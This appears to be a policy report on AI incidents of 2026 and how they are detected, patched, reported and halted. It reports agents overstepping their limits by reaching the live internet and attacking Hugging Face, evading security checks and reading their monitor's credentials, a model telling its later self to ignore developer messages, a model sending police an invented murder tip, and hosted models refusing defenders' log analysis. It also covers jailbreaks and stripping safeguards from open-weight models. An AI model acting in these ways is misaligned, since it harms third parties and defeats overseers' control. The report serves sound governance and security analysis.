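On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, which it had found by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it discovered that the scan had overlooked a set of tests with internet access. Those tests included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In all four cases Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

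Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company used AI agents for the first search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter selected the 9.2 million (about 2%) that showed signs of internet access, and Claude examined those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The first search allowed prompt disclosure but left the count incomplete, which is a reasonable trade-off if someone checks the count afterwards.

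Even the wider search missed at least one unwanted action. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic sells to businesses, had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was testing the model on randomly chosen web pages, one of which contained the police form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the suspect's description, although the page gave no description. The tip went to spam, and police did not pass it on for investigation.

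Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and disclosed it on 9 October. Detection took 72 days and disclosure another 11. Philadelphia police called the delay "unacceptable". The delay did little harm in this case, but detectives who received a false tip could have pursued an innocent person long before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip.

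The tip is also a less clear-cut breach than the attacks. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms. A monitor designed to detect stolen passwords or break-ins would have been unlikely to flag the use of a public form, which may be why the tip surfaced so late.

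Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the summer's incidents had different causes but that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". This fits AISI and Anthropic, which recorded what their agents were doing but did not check the records in time. It fits OpenAI less well, because its security tool raised an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in and staff correctly interpreted what the alert showed.

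OpenAI has since published a voluntary framework for disclosing such cases. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches this behaviour. Until then, it can't test how its agents behave on live websites, where many of its customers use them.

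## Open-weight models: copies the developer cannot update

OpenAI could restore an earlier GPT-4o, and Anthropic could retrain a classifier for Fable 5, because each company controlled the model its customers were using. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control when it publishes the parameters. It can upload a corrected version within minutes but can't install it on anyone else's computer. The first mpox doses took 30 days to get from Kinshasa to a patient, but a patch to an open-weight model may never reach some copies.

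Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a fix for an open-weight model works only if other developers choose to adopt it. Z.ai, where some of these researchers work, has this problem because it publishes the weights of its GLM models. Its 12-hour global rollback can only cover the copies it hosts.

### Why old versions stay in use

Some users never hear about a patch because the developer can't see who is running the model. Some copies also run where no automatic update could reach them, such as on a closed network that an organisation may use to protect sensitive data. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes a Chinese military project that called for models from four developers to run on a network cut off from the internet.

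Other copies have changed too much for the patch to work. Many businesses fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, and this changes its parameters. Replacing the fine-tuned model with the corrected original would erase that work, so the business has to fine-tune the corrected version and test it again. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards even when the new examples are harmless, according to research that Tse and colleagues cite. A fine-tuned copy may therefore have faults that the original developer never saw.

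Some people prefer the old version of a model. ChatGPT users had to persuade OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, but people who have downloaded a model can keep the file. Criminals have an even stronger reason to avoid a patch that makes the model refuse their requests. One skilled person can also remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for others who lack the skill to do it.

### Fixed versions of hosted models

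Hosted models have a milder form of this problem. A business that builds software around a model tests it against that model's behaviour, and an update can break the software. Providers therefore let business customers keep using a named version until they are ready to move. ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test* mentions that in July 2026 the delivery company DoorDash was running a system on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, although the newer Fable 5 was available. Retraining Fable 5 would not have changed either older model.

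The provider of a hosted model runs the servers, so it can put a new classifier in front of every version or retire a version that it can't make safe. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that a government order restricted access to Fable 5 only for foreigners, but Anthropic switched the model off for everyone because it couldn't check each user's nationality in real time. A provider that leaves a faulty version running has decided that breaking its customers' software would be worse. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't have that choice, because it can't switch off copies that other people run.

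### Chinese models in American companies

In April 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives began investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their Republican chairmen were mainly worried about dependence on China. But the investigation also illustrates how hard it would be to find the copies of these models, which would be the first step in fixing a dangerous fault in them.

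The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published their joint report on 20 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model site over the preceding year. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since a company may download a model many times, or download it once and run it for millions of customers. Spending is also a poor measure, since Airbnb and DoorDash both told the committees they had paid nothing to a Chinese developer.

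Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. This became public only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. If Moonshot had announced a dangerous fault in the model before then, Cursor's customers would have had no reason to think it affected them.

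*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the chairmen's warning that removing Chinese models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. They based this on experience with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee called that equipment a threat in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. That replacement required engineers to visit sites and swap physical equipment. For AI models, the chairmen write in their foreword only that replacing the descendants "can take months of work".

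DoorDash gave the committees a more direct estimate. It had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and running costs. DoorDash said that replacing one model, which was embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. The company had an interest in appearing flexible, and many firms have fewer engineers. Replacing models across the whole economy could still take years, since somebody would have to trace the copies first, and even six months is far too slow for a response to a dangerous fault.

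Companies have ordinary reasons for choosing these models. *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) records that the chairmen acknowledged the models' capabilities, lower costs and scope for customisation when they wrote to DoorDash in July. DoorDash sends simpler code reviews to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder ones to Fable 5. In the company's own test, this pair performed better and cost less than the system based on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models, amid talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese ones.

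The chairmen proposed an AI bill of materials, a list of the models behind a product and where they came from. This would help responders regardless of their views on China, because a company that knew which models it was running could at least tell whether a warning applied to it. The list would have to include every model from which those models were derived. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) describes Cisco research which found that a country-of-origin label can hide a product's ancestor models.

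Responders also need users to report faults, because a developer can't monitor conversations on other people's computers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, recommend collecting reports from the whole chain of companies that adapt and deploy a model.

### What still works once the weights are public

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) showed that locally run open-weight models could power a program that spreads itself from one computer to another. Because the program doesn't use any provider's service, no provider could ban its account, filter its requests or switch it off. The model's developer wouldn't know that the program was running.

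Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and ModelScope can take a dangerous model down. This stops new downloads from that site, which may keep the model from many casual users, but it doesn't delete existing copies, and anyone who has one can upload it again under another name. Researchers have developed hidden marks that identify a model's descendants. These marks could help hosts find such copies, though Tse and colleagues note that people can defeat them with some effort. Takedown is more effective when the company storing the model also runs it for customers. The firm whose servers run Airbnb's Qwen models could presumably stop them within minutes, but Airbnb's customers would lose the assistant.

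A corrected release reaches the people who are willing to install it. Suppose half of a model's use runs on the original and half on fine-tuned descendants. If 80% of the original's users install the correction, and the makers of 30% of the descendants rebuild on it, then the patched share is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

If the fault is accidental, the patch prevents about half the harm, and more if the developer can persuade the largest users to install it. If the problem is misuse, the patch may prevent almost none, because the people it was meant to stop are among those who keep the old version.

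Developers still have to worry about old copies because safeguards don't yet survive everything a user can do to a model. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences against tampering, and could largely remove the safeguards from every one while keeping most of its general ability. They also note that the inventors of such defences often report resistance to thousands of steps of hostile training, while outside testers find that the best ones last several hundred.

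Those 21 models were small, but larger ones don't seem to be safer. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the House report, the refusal rate of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 fell from roughly 95% to 3–6% after a modification that cost an estimated $4,400.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better than patching a model afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained this way resisted hostile retraining far better than patched models and did no worse on unrelated tasks. Tse and colleagues call the approach one of the most durable defences available, since a user can't reactivate knowledge that the model never acquired. A user can still supply the missing information, for instance by connecting the model to a search tool. The approach probably suits weapons knowledge better than hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Developers also have to choose what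 to leave out before training begins, so the approach can't help with a danger discovered after release.

Staged release delays the point at which a developer loses control of a model. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws. Before the weights were released, vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Tse and colleagues present this as a good example of staged release, though Z.ai was helping to assess its own work.

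*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers used simple techniques to get past the published model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the model's developer, but anyone with suitable hardware can repeat the tests because the weights are public. Two weeks was evidently too short to make the safeguards robust, and after 28 August Z.ai could no longer strengthen them in copies that people had already downloaded.

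A longer delay before releasing a model's weights can give defenders time to prepare. Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability is similar to GLM-5.3's, only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software in the roughly five months before GLM-5.3 became available. While a model is only hosted, its developer controls every copy and can also find and patch jailbreaks.

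Defending likely targets is the only one of these measures that doesn't depend on reaching the model. Once a company has fixed a vulnerability, it no longer matters which model an attacker uses to look for it. iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM* lists AI-assisted searches for weaknesses and dividing networks into small sections among the defences against a program like the one in the Toronto study. For biological threats, Tse and colleagues mention screening by companies that make DNA to order. These defences also have a distribution problem, because the owners of vulnerable systems must install the fixes. But most owners want to be protected, unlike a criminal who wants to keep an old copy of a model unchanged.

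### Open weights in an emergency

The developer's lack of control also helps defenders, who need no permission to study an open-weight model, retrain it or use it during a crisis. Hossain and colleagues could modify their 21 models in ways that a hosted service would not allow. An outsider can write a patch before the developer does. Tse and colleagues caution that this helps only if people have the skills to find faults and are coordinated enough to act on them.

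The best-known example comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack with help from a Chinese open-weight model. Hugging Face's own *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits that model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, only with the analysis that followed detection. The company detected the break-in with a system that uses language models to sort security alerts, but the disclosure doesn't name those models.

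Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to examine. It first tried hosted models, which Tom's Hardware identifies as Fable 5 and an earlier Opus, but they refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own servers. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left its systems during the analysis. The model therefore sped up characterisation, but there is no public evidence that it helped with detection.

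Hugging Face earns money from hosting open models, so it had a reason to publicise this. But it said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other companies to prepare for incidents by choosing and checking a capable model they can run themselves. Such a model also keeps working if a provider withdraws its own, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

That preparation is expensive for a small organisation. According to Cornelißen, GLM-5.3, the successor to the model Hugging Face used, needs at least 217 gigabytes, too much for an ordinary office computer. Alternatively, providers of hosted models could approve incident responders to use versions with fewer filters, much as Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation. A company would have to get that approval before an attack, since the attackers gained administrator access at Hugging Face in less than 13 hours.

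## Who must be told and who can order a stop: incident rules of 2025 and 2026

In most of the world, a developer whose model does something dangerous has no specific duty to report it. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require reports of some serious incidents, although New York's has not taken effect yet. OpenAI has adopted its own disclosure rules, and three US agencies have published voluntary guidance.

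Reporting affects response time because people can't act on an incident they haven't heard about. Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that it had been broken into, but didn't learn until 20 July that the intruders were OpenAI's agents.

| Rule and status | What counts | When the clock starts | Deadline | Who is told | Power to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: law, in force since 1 January 2026 | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from loss of control or from stolen or altered model weights; some deception of the developer | Discovery | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, police or another suitable authority | None |
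| New York's RAISE Act: law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | None |
| EU AI Act: law, with duties since August 2025 and enforcement since August 2026 | Serious incidents involving the most capable models on the market | The provider learns of the incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office, part of the European Commission | The Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall |
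| EU code of practice: voluntary way to comply with the Act | As in the Act | The provider learns that its model was involved | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office | As in the Act |
| OpenAI's framework: company policy, September 2026 | Suspected misbehaviour by its models | Not before an employee flags the case | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases | The public | None for outsiders |
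| Federal key practices: voluntary guidance, October 2026 | Control incidents and near misses | No binding rule | No binding deadline | Affected parties, government and the public | None |

SB 53 sets a high threshold for reporting. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. Short of that, a developer must report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, even if no one is hurt, when the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

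New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025 that would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, she and the legislature agreed on amendments that dropped this ban and brought the text close to California's. New York kept a much shorter reporting deadline, but the time is counted only from when the developer decides that a reportable incident has occurred.

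The EU code sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay". A company that signs the code has two days to submit a first report of serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. The company submits fuller reports later.

OpenAI's framework covers many events that fall below the legal thresholds. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee may flag a suspected case, which safety and alignment staff then sort. OpenAI says it will publish within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve other companies, take longer. Security or legal obligations can also delay the details, though OpenAI may issue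 an initial notice first. Employees who want a case disclosed but are overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

When OpenAI announced these rules on 16 September, it also disclosed six incidents, the earliest from the previous October. In one, a model had written instructions in its own summaries telling its later self to ignore developer messages. No law in the table clearly required OpenAI to disclose that incident. But OpenAI decides what to disclose and can change the rules at any time.

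### The Hugging Face break-in under these rules

California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. This is probably because nobody died or was hurt. The clause on deception comes closer to applying, because METR and Redwood found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies, and OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, not trying to make them deceive it. Officials would still have had to find that the evasion showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which is hard to establish from one attack.

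OpenAI notified EU authorities, but it is less clear whether it had to. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the Act's reporting duties apply once a model is on the market, and that an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was on the market, so a regulator could argue that the duty applied through that model. It would be odd, though, if the duty to report an attack depended on which model took part.

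Even a clear duty to report would not have led to an investigation. GovAI notes that, after an incident, the EU does not require an independent inquiry or require developers to share what they learned with the rest of the industry. METR and Redwood could investigate only at OpenAI's invitation and on its terms.

The starting point of the clock would have mattered more than the length of the deadline. OpenAI had three possible moments of discovery. These are the dates by which it would have had to report, if the activity had counted as an incident:

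| Clock starts | New York, 72 hours | EU code, 5 days | California, 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: a team sees agents reaching the internet | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| 27 June: on-call staff trace a network scan to the agents | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 19 July: the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests | 22 July | 24 July | 3 August |

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, so it would have met every deadline in the last row. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. If the reporting period had started in May, all three deadlines would have required a report well before the attack. If it had started on 27 June, California's deadline would have fallen a day after the attack began.

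A deadline that runs from discovery can reward a company for looking less hard for incidents. Anthropic disclosed its model's false murder tip 11 days after finding it, well within California's limit, but Philadelphia police counted 83 days from when the tip arrived. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, uses the same case to show that a response can look very different depending on when the count starts. Legislators can't set a deadline for noticing an incident, but they could require developers to monitor their agents and specify that a company knows of an incident once its on-call staff do.

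Some incidents do not clearly fit any category. OpenAI's agents also filled a German wiki, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* observes that this was not clearly a security breach or serious harm, the two kinds of event for which the EU code sets deadlines. It adds that, according to Reuters, OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and said nothing. OpenAI promised a disclosure framework when it confirmed the incident, so the people who exposed the incident deserve at least some of the credit for the framework.

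### Ten federal practices

In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the US government, published voluntary guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It uses the Trump administration's term for advanced AI, "super intelligence", for such systems.

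| Stage | Practices | A failure from 2026 that they address |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff and organisational readiness | OpenAI's agents turned a shared server into a message board |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Checking and securing the monitors | The agents read the credentials of the tool that was watching them |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence; 6. Shutting down the activity | In September, OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed |
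| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before agents resume work | Agents escaped through the rebuilt server in under 47 hours |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Hugging Face waited four days to learn who had attacked it |

Much of the advice under the first two practices is ordinary security that treats the AI agent as a potential intruder. Developers should give agents only the access a task needs, discard the infrastructure after each use, and route any internet traffic through a monitored gateway. They should also expect agents to find and exploit mistakes frequently, a stronger assumption than most companies make about their own software.

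The agencies also want developers to set criteria and severity scores before an incident, run drills, and open a channel through which outsiders can report one. Agreed criteria might have changed OpenAI's decision of 27 June. The reporting channel would have helped less in that case, because Hugging Face didn't know whom to contact.

According to Hoefer, the guidance also asks developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and write an after-action report. Some of this takes weeks, so a developer would have to notify people before it could explain what had happened, as AISI did when it described Mythos 5's attack in August and explained it in October.

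The three agencies define a control incident as an event in which an agent takes "significant" and "uninstructed" actions that undermine the rules or safeguards its operator relies on. "Uninstructed" excludes anything directed by the operator or an attacker, so jailbreaks do not count, nor do attacks that hide instructions in a web page for the agent to read. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, which targets a system, a control incident originates in the system itself.

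This definition covers far more than California's. It requires no injury, and it applies during training, testing and use, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The behaviour of OpenAI's agents would have met the definition in late May, when they first reached the internet. The definition also covers breaches of implicit policies. Anthropic had never told Claude Haiku 4.5 not to fill in forms, but sending the police an invented tip would probably qualify, because the agencies list unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example.

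The weak point is the word "significant". An agent that reads one file it should have ignored has broken a control, but reporting every such case would be useless. The agencies have left a common severity score for future work, so for now each developer decides which incidents are significant.

### Near misses

The same guidance defines a control near miss as an event that did not become an incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. The notes that agents left on OpenAI's server in mid-May, before any of them had reached the internet, might have qualified. An outside reader who read several such reports from different companies could have spotted the pattern before any single company did.

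GovAI wants the mandatory regimes to cover near misses, and also incidents during training, testing and internal use. The second change would have brought most of the summer's cases under the law. Near misses are harder to write into a statute because there could be so many. Anthropic searched past transcripts and found 9.2 million with signs of internet access. If one in 10,000 of those had been a near miss, the company would have had to file 920 reports, each with an explanation.

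*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and treats mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as separate design choices. A regulator can use both, by requiring reports of serious events and accepting voluntary reports of the rest. Some incidents will go unreported when reporting is voluntary, but an agency that receives thousands of compulsory reports may overlook them too.

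Reports to a government also don't automatically reach other developers. NIST's slides for a May 2026 workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish formal notification of an authority from the continuous exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. A coalition of more than 120 organisations has proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange for the second purpose. Axios' *Tech giants are pushing for a new AI agent incident reporting framework* reports that members would disclose unauthorised access, data breaches, and cases in which an agent kept probing a target after it had begun to suspect something was wrong, which closely fits what Mythos 5 did.

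### Candid reports as evidence

A good incident report records what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that plaintiffs, regulators and prosecutors would want the same record. A company's lawyers will therefore tend to prefer a short, late report.

A developer that reports an incident to the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, has reason to wonder whether prosecutors will read the report. The Next Web reports that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents on the Hugging Face attack, and that Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena. In November 2026 the US Justice Department set up a group to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that this group is also the department's main link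 to the Super Intelligence Force.

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, which failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, report that the administration took a more active stance after this disclosure, and the task force began by telling developers that they must disclose incidents immediately. "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", it warned, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force had not yet designed a process for receiving the reports, and a few days later it gave that job to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Anthropic had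 reported the visa applications itself, so a threatening reply could easily have discouraged other companies from reporting their own incidents.

By November the task force was discussing legal protection for those who report incidents, but mainly for operators of critical infrastructure rather than AI developers. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) describes two separate discussions on 12 November. Michael spoke about progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. Members also considered how to let operators such as banks and energy companies report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

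The resulting recommendation concerns companies affected by AI-driven attacks. The task force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that report vulnerabilities and incidents voluntarily and in good faith, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, as relayed by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). It also wanted clearer reporting rules with less duplication. These changes would help companies like Hugging Face. The recommendation does not clearly cover a developer whose own agents carried out the attack, although the developer usually knows most about the cause.

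Even the victims' existing protection is uncertain. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that monitor their networks defensively and share what they find, but when the task force met, the Act was due to expire in December 2026.

GovAI recommends that governments pilot safe harbours, which reduce the legal risk for a company that reports early and candidly. Alongside these, it would require developers to preserve specified data, make it easier to trace an agent's actions to whoever runs it, accept independent investigations of serious cases, and produce a repair plan that somebody later checks. The safe harbour is easier to defend as part of this package than alone, because investigators would not have to rely on the company's own report.

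Other proposals would give developers much more legal protection. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes immunity from liability as a "carrot" that governments can offer in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, took this approach to catastrophes. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), it would limit lawsuits over harms such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. A company that had published these general reports could cause a disaster through ordinary carelessness and still be protected, so the bill does little to encourage quick reporting of particular incidents.

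Critics of such bargains want to strengthen liability. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, would make developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm their models cause. Victims would not have to prove that the model was defective. Developers of open-weight models would also be liable, for five years after release, for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from versions modified by other people.

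Strict liability might make it less risky for a company to report an incident candidly. If a victim doesn't have to show that the company was careless, a report that admits carelessness adds less to the case against it. The report could still reveal that the company's model caused the harm, which the victim must prove. Most of the incidents of 2026 were also nowhere near catastrophic, so ordinary law would continue to apply to them.

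Mackenzie Arnold, a director at the research institute LawAI, called voluntary reports insufficient and asked for mandatory reporting with power to investigate. Reuters' summary of recent incidents supports this view, since companies often disclosed them weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. A safe harbour would not have led companies to report incidents they had not noticed.

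American aviation shows that a narrower protection can work. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and victims of a crash can still sue. An AI version could prevent a prompt report from being used to fine the company that filed it, while leaving victims free to claim for their losses and prove their case with other evidence. SB 53 provides a small part of this protection. It exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, which keeps them from journalists and competitors, but a court can still order a company to disclose what it knew.

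### Who can order a stop

Developers can stop their own models, so a public power to halt them matters mainly when a developer disagrees about the danger or is unwilling to act. The EU has the clearest such power. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a provider that refuses. It has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The power applies to models on the market, so it is poorly suited to stopping an experiment inside a company.

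The United States has no equivalent law. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that an executive order of June 2026 disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Ten days later, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5, and the company switched the model off for everybody. The government had no general power to stop a model, but this restriction had nearly the same effect.

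That case can support either side. The order contained the possible danger about a day after Amazon's call, while Anthropic still thought the jailbreak was minor. If the technique had been as serious as officials feared, waiting for agreement would have been a mistake. But hundreds of millions of people lost access to the model over a finding when there was no agreed way to measure its severity. A written standard might have led to a narrower or shorter order.

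Vague triggers are also a danger in reporting laws. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, objects that a proposed federal framework does not define "severe risk", although the term determines which duties on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability apply. The framework would leave the tests to a government centre that works with the companies being tested. The institute also notes that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, and that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Officials are unlikely to find it easier to decide when to switch off a model.

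If the power to order a stop is vague, a cautious official may hesitate to use it because the company could sue, and a hostile one could use it against a company the government dislikes. Legislators could reduce both risks by naming specific events as triggers, such as an agent gaining administrator access to somebody else's systems, and by making an order expire within days unless an independent body renews it. Officials would still need some discretion, because a list of named events will miss new kinds of failure. The harm from a mistaken order also varies enormously. Pausing an internal hacking test for three days delays some of the developer's research, whereas withdrawing a model can interrupt its customers' work across the world, so it would make sense to require much less evidence for the pause.

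Britain is debating whether to create its own power to halt deployment. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the country's rules, including no mandatory incident reporting, no powers to restrict or halt deployment, and weak controls on what companies do with a model before release. AISI is not a regulator, and the committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act "when public and company safety assessments differ". The argument over Fable 5 fits that description. The committee can only make recommendations, and the government has to decide whether to legislate.

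A power to order a stop would do little without a duty to report incidents. On 27 June 2026 nobody outside OpenAI knew that agents were scanning its network, so no official could have ordered a stop. The lack of controls on internal testing may therefore matter more than the lack of a power to withdraw a product.

The US government may instead leave part of this work to industry. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief who leads the task force, may let leading developers set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body would probably understand the technology better than a new agency. But its members would be competitors, who might want to stop a rival's model or might all prefer never to stop one.

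National powers also apply only within a country's borders. The House of Commons committee notes that most leading developers are American or Chinese and outside Britain's jurisdiction, so a British order could block a service for British users but could not stop a training run in California. The committee is collecting evidence on a global safety convention, which it hopes Britain can promote during its G20 presidency in 2027.

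After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported that month. The channel could be valuable if an American AI agent broke into Chinese systems, or the reverse, because the victim might mistake the attack for a deliberate act by the other state. A quick message that no human had ordered it could prevent a dangerous response. But the government sending that message would first have to know that an agent from its country was responsible, and OpenAI took until 20 July to connect its own agents with an attack that had begun on 11 July.

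## Where the delays arose, and how far the pandemic comparison holds

The table below shows how many days each stage took in the main pandemic and AI cases. For vaccines and diagnostic tests, the patch is the product, the release test includes trials and regulatory approval, and distribution includes mass production. The Covid-19 rows start from the genome, except Omicron, which starts from the report to WHO. The mpox row starts from WHO's first declaration.

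| Case | Detection | Characterisation | Patch | Release test | Distribution | Bottleneck | Prepared beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine, US | unknown | unknown | 65 | 277 | 164 | Release test | mRNA platform, spike design |
| Omicron update, US | unknown | unknown | 280, with release test | included | unknown | Probably release test | Factories, agreed antibody route |
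| Covid-19 test, US | unknown | unknown | 24, with approval | 24 more to replace faulty kits | unknown | Tied | PCR method |
| Covid-19 test, South Korea | unknown | unknown | 24, with approval | included | 3 | Patch | Emergency route, several suppliers |
| Mpox vaccine, DRC | unknown | unknown | none needed | about 700 | about 105 | Approval, along with supply | Vaccine approved elsewhere |
| Sudan virus, Uganda, 2022 | unknown | unknown | vaccines existed | never started | 79 to 80 to fill and ship doses | Supply | Bulk vaccine |
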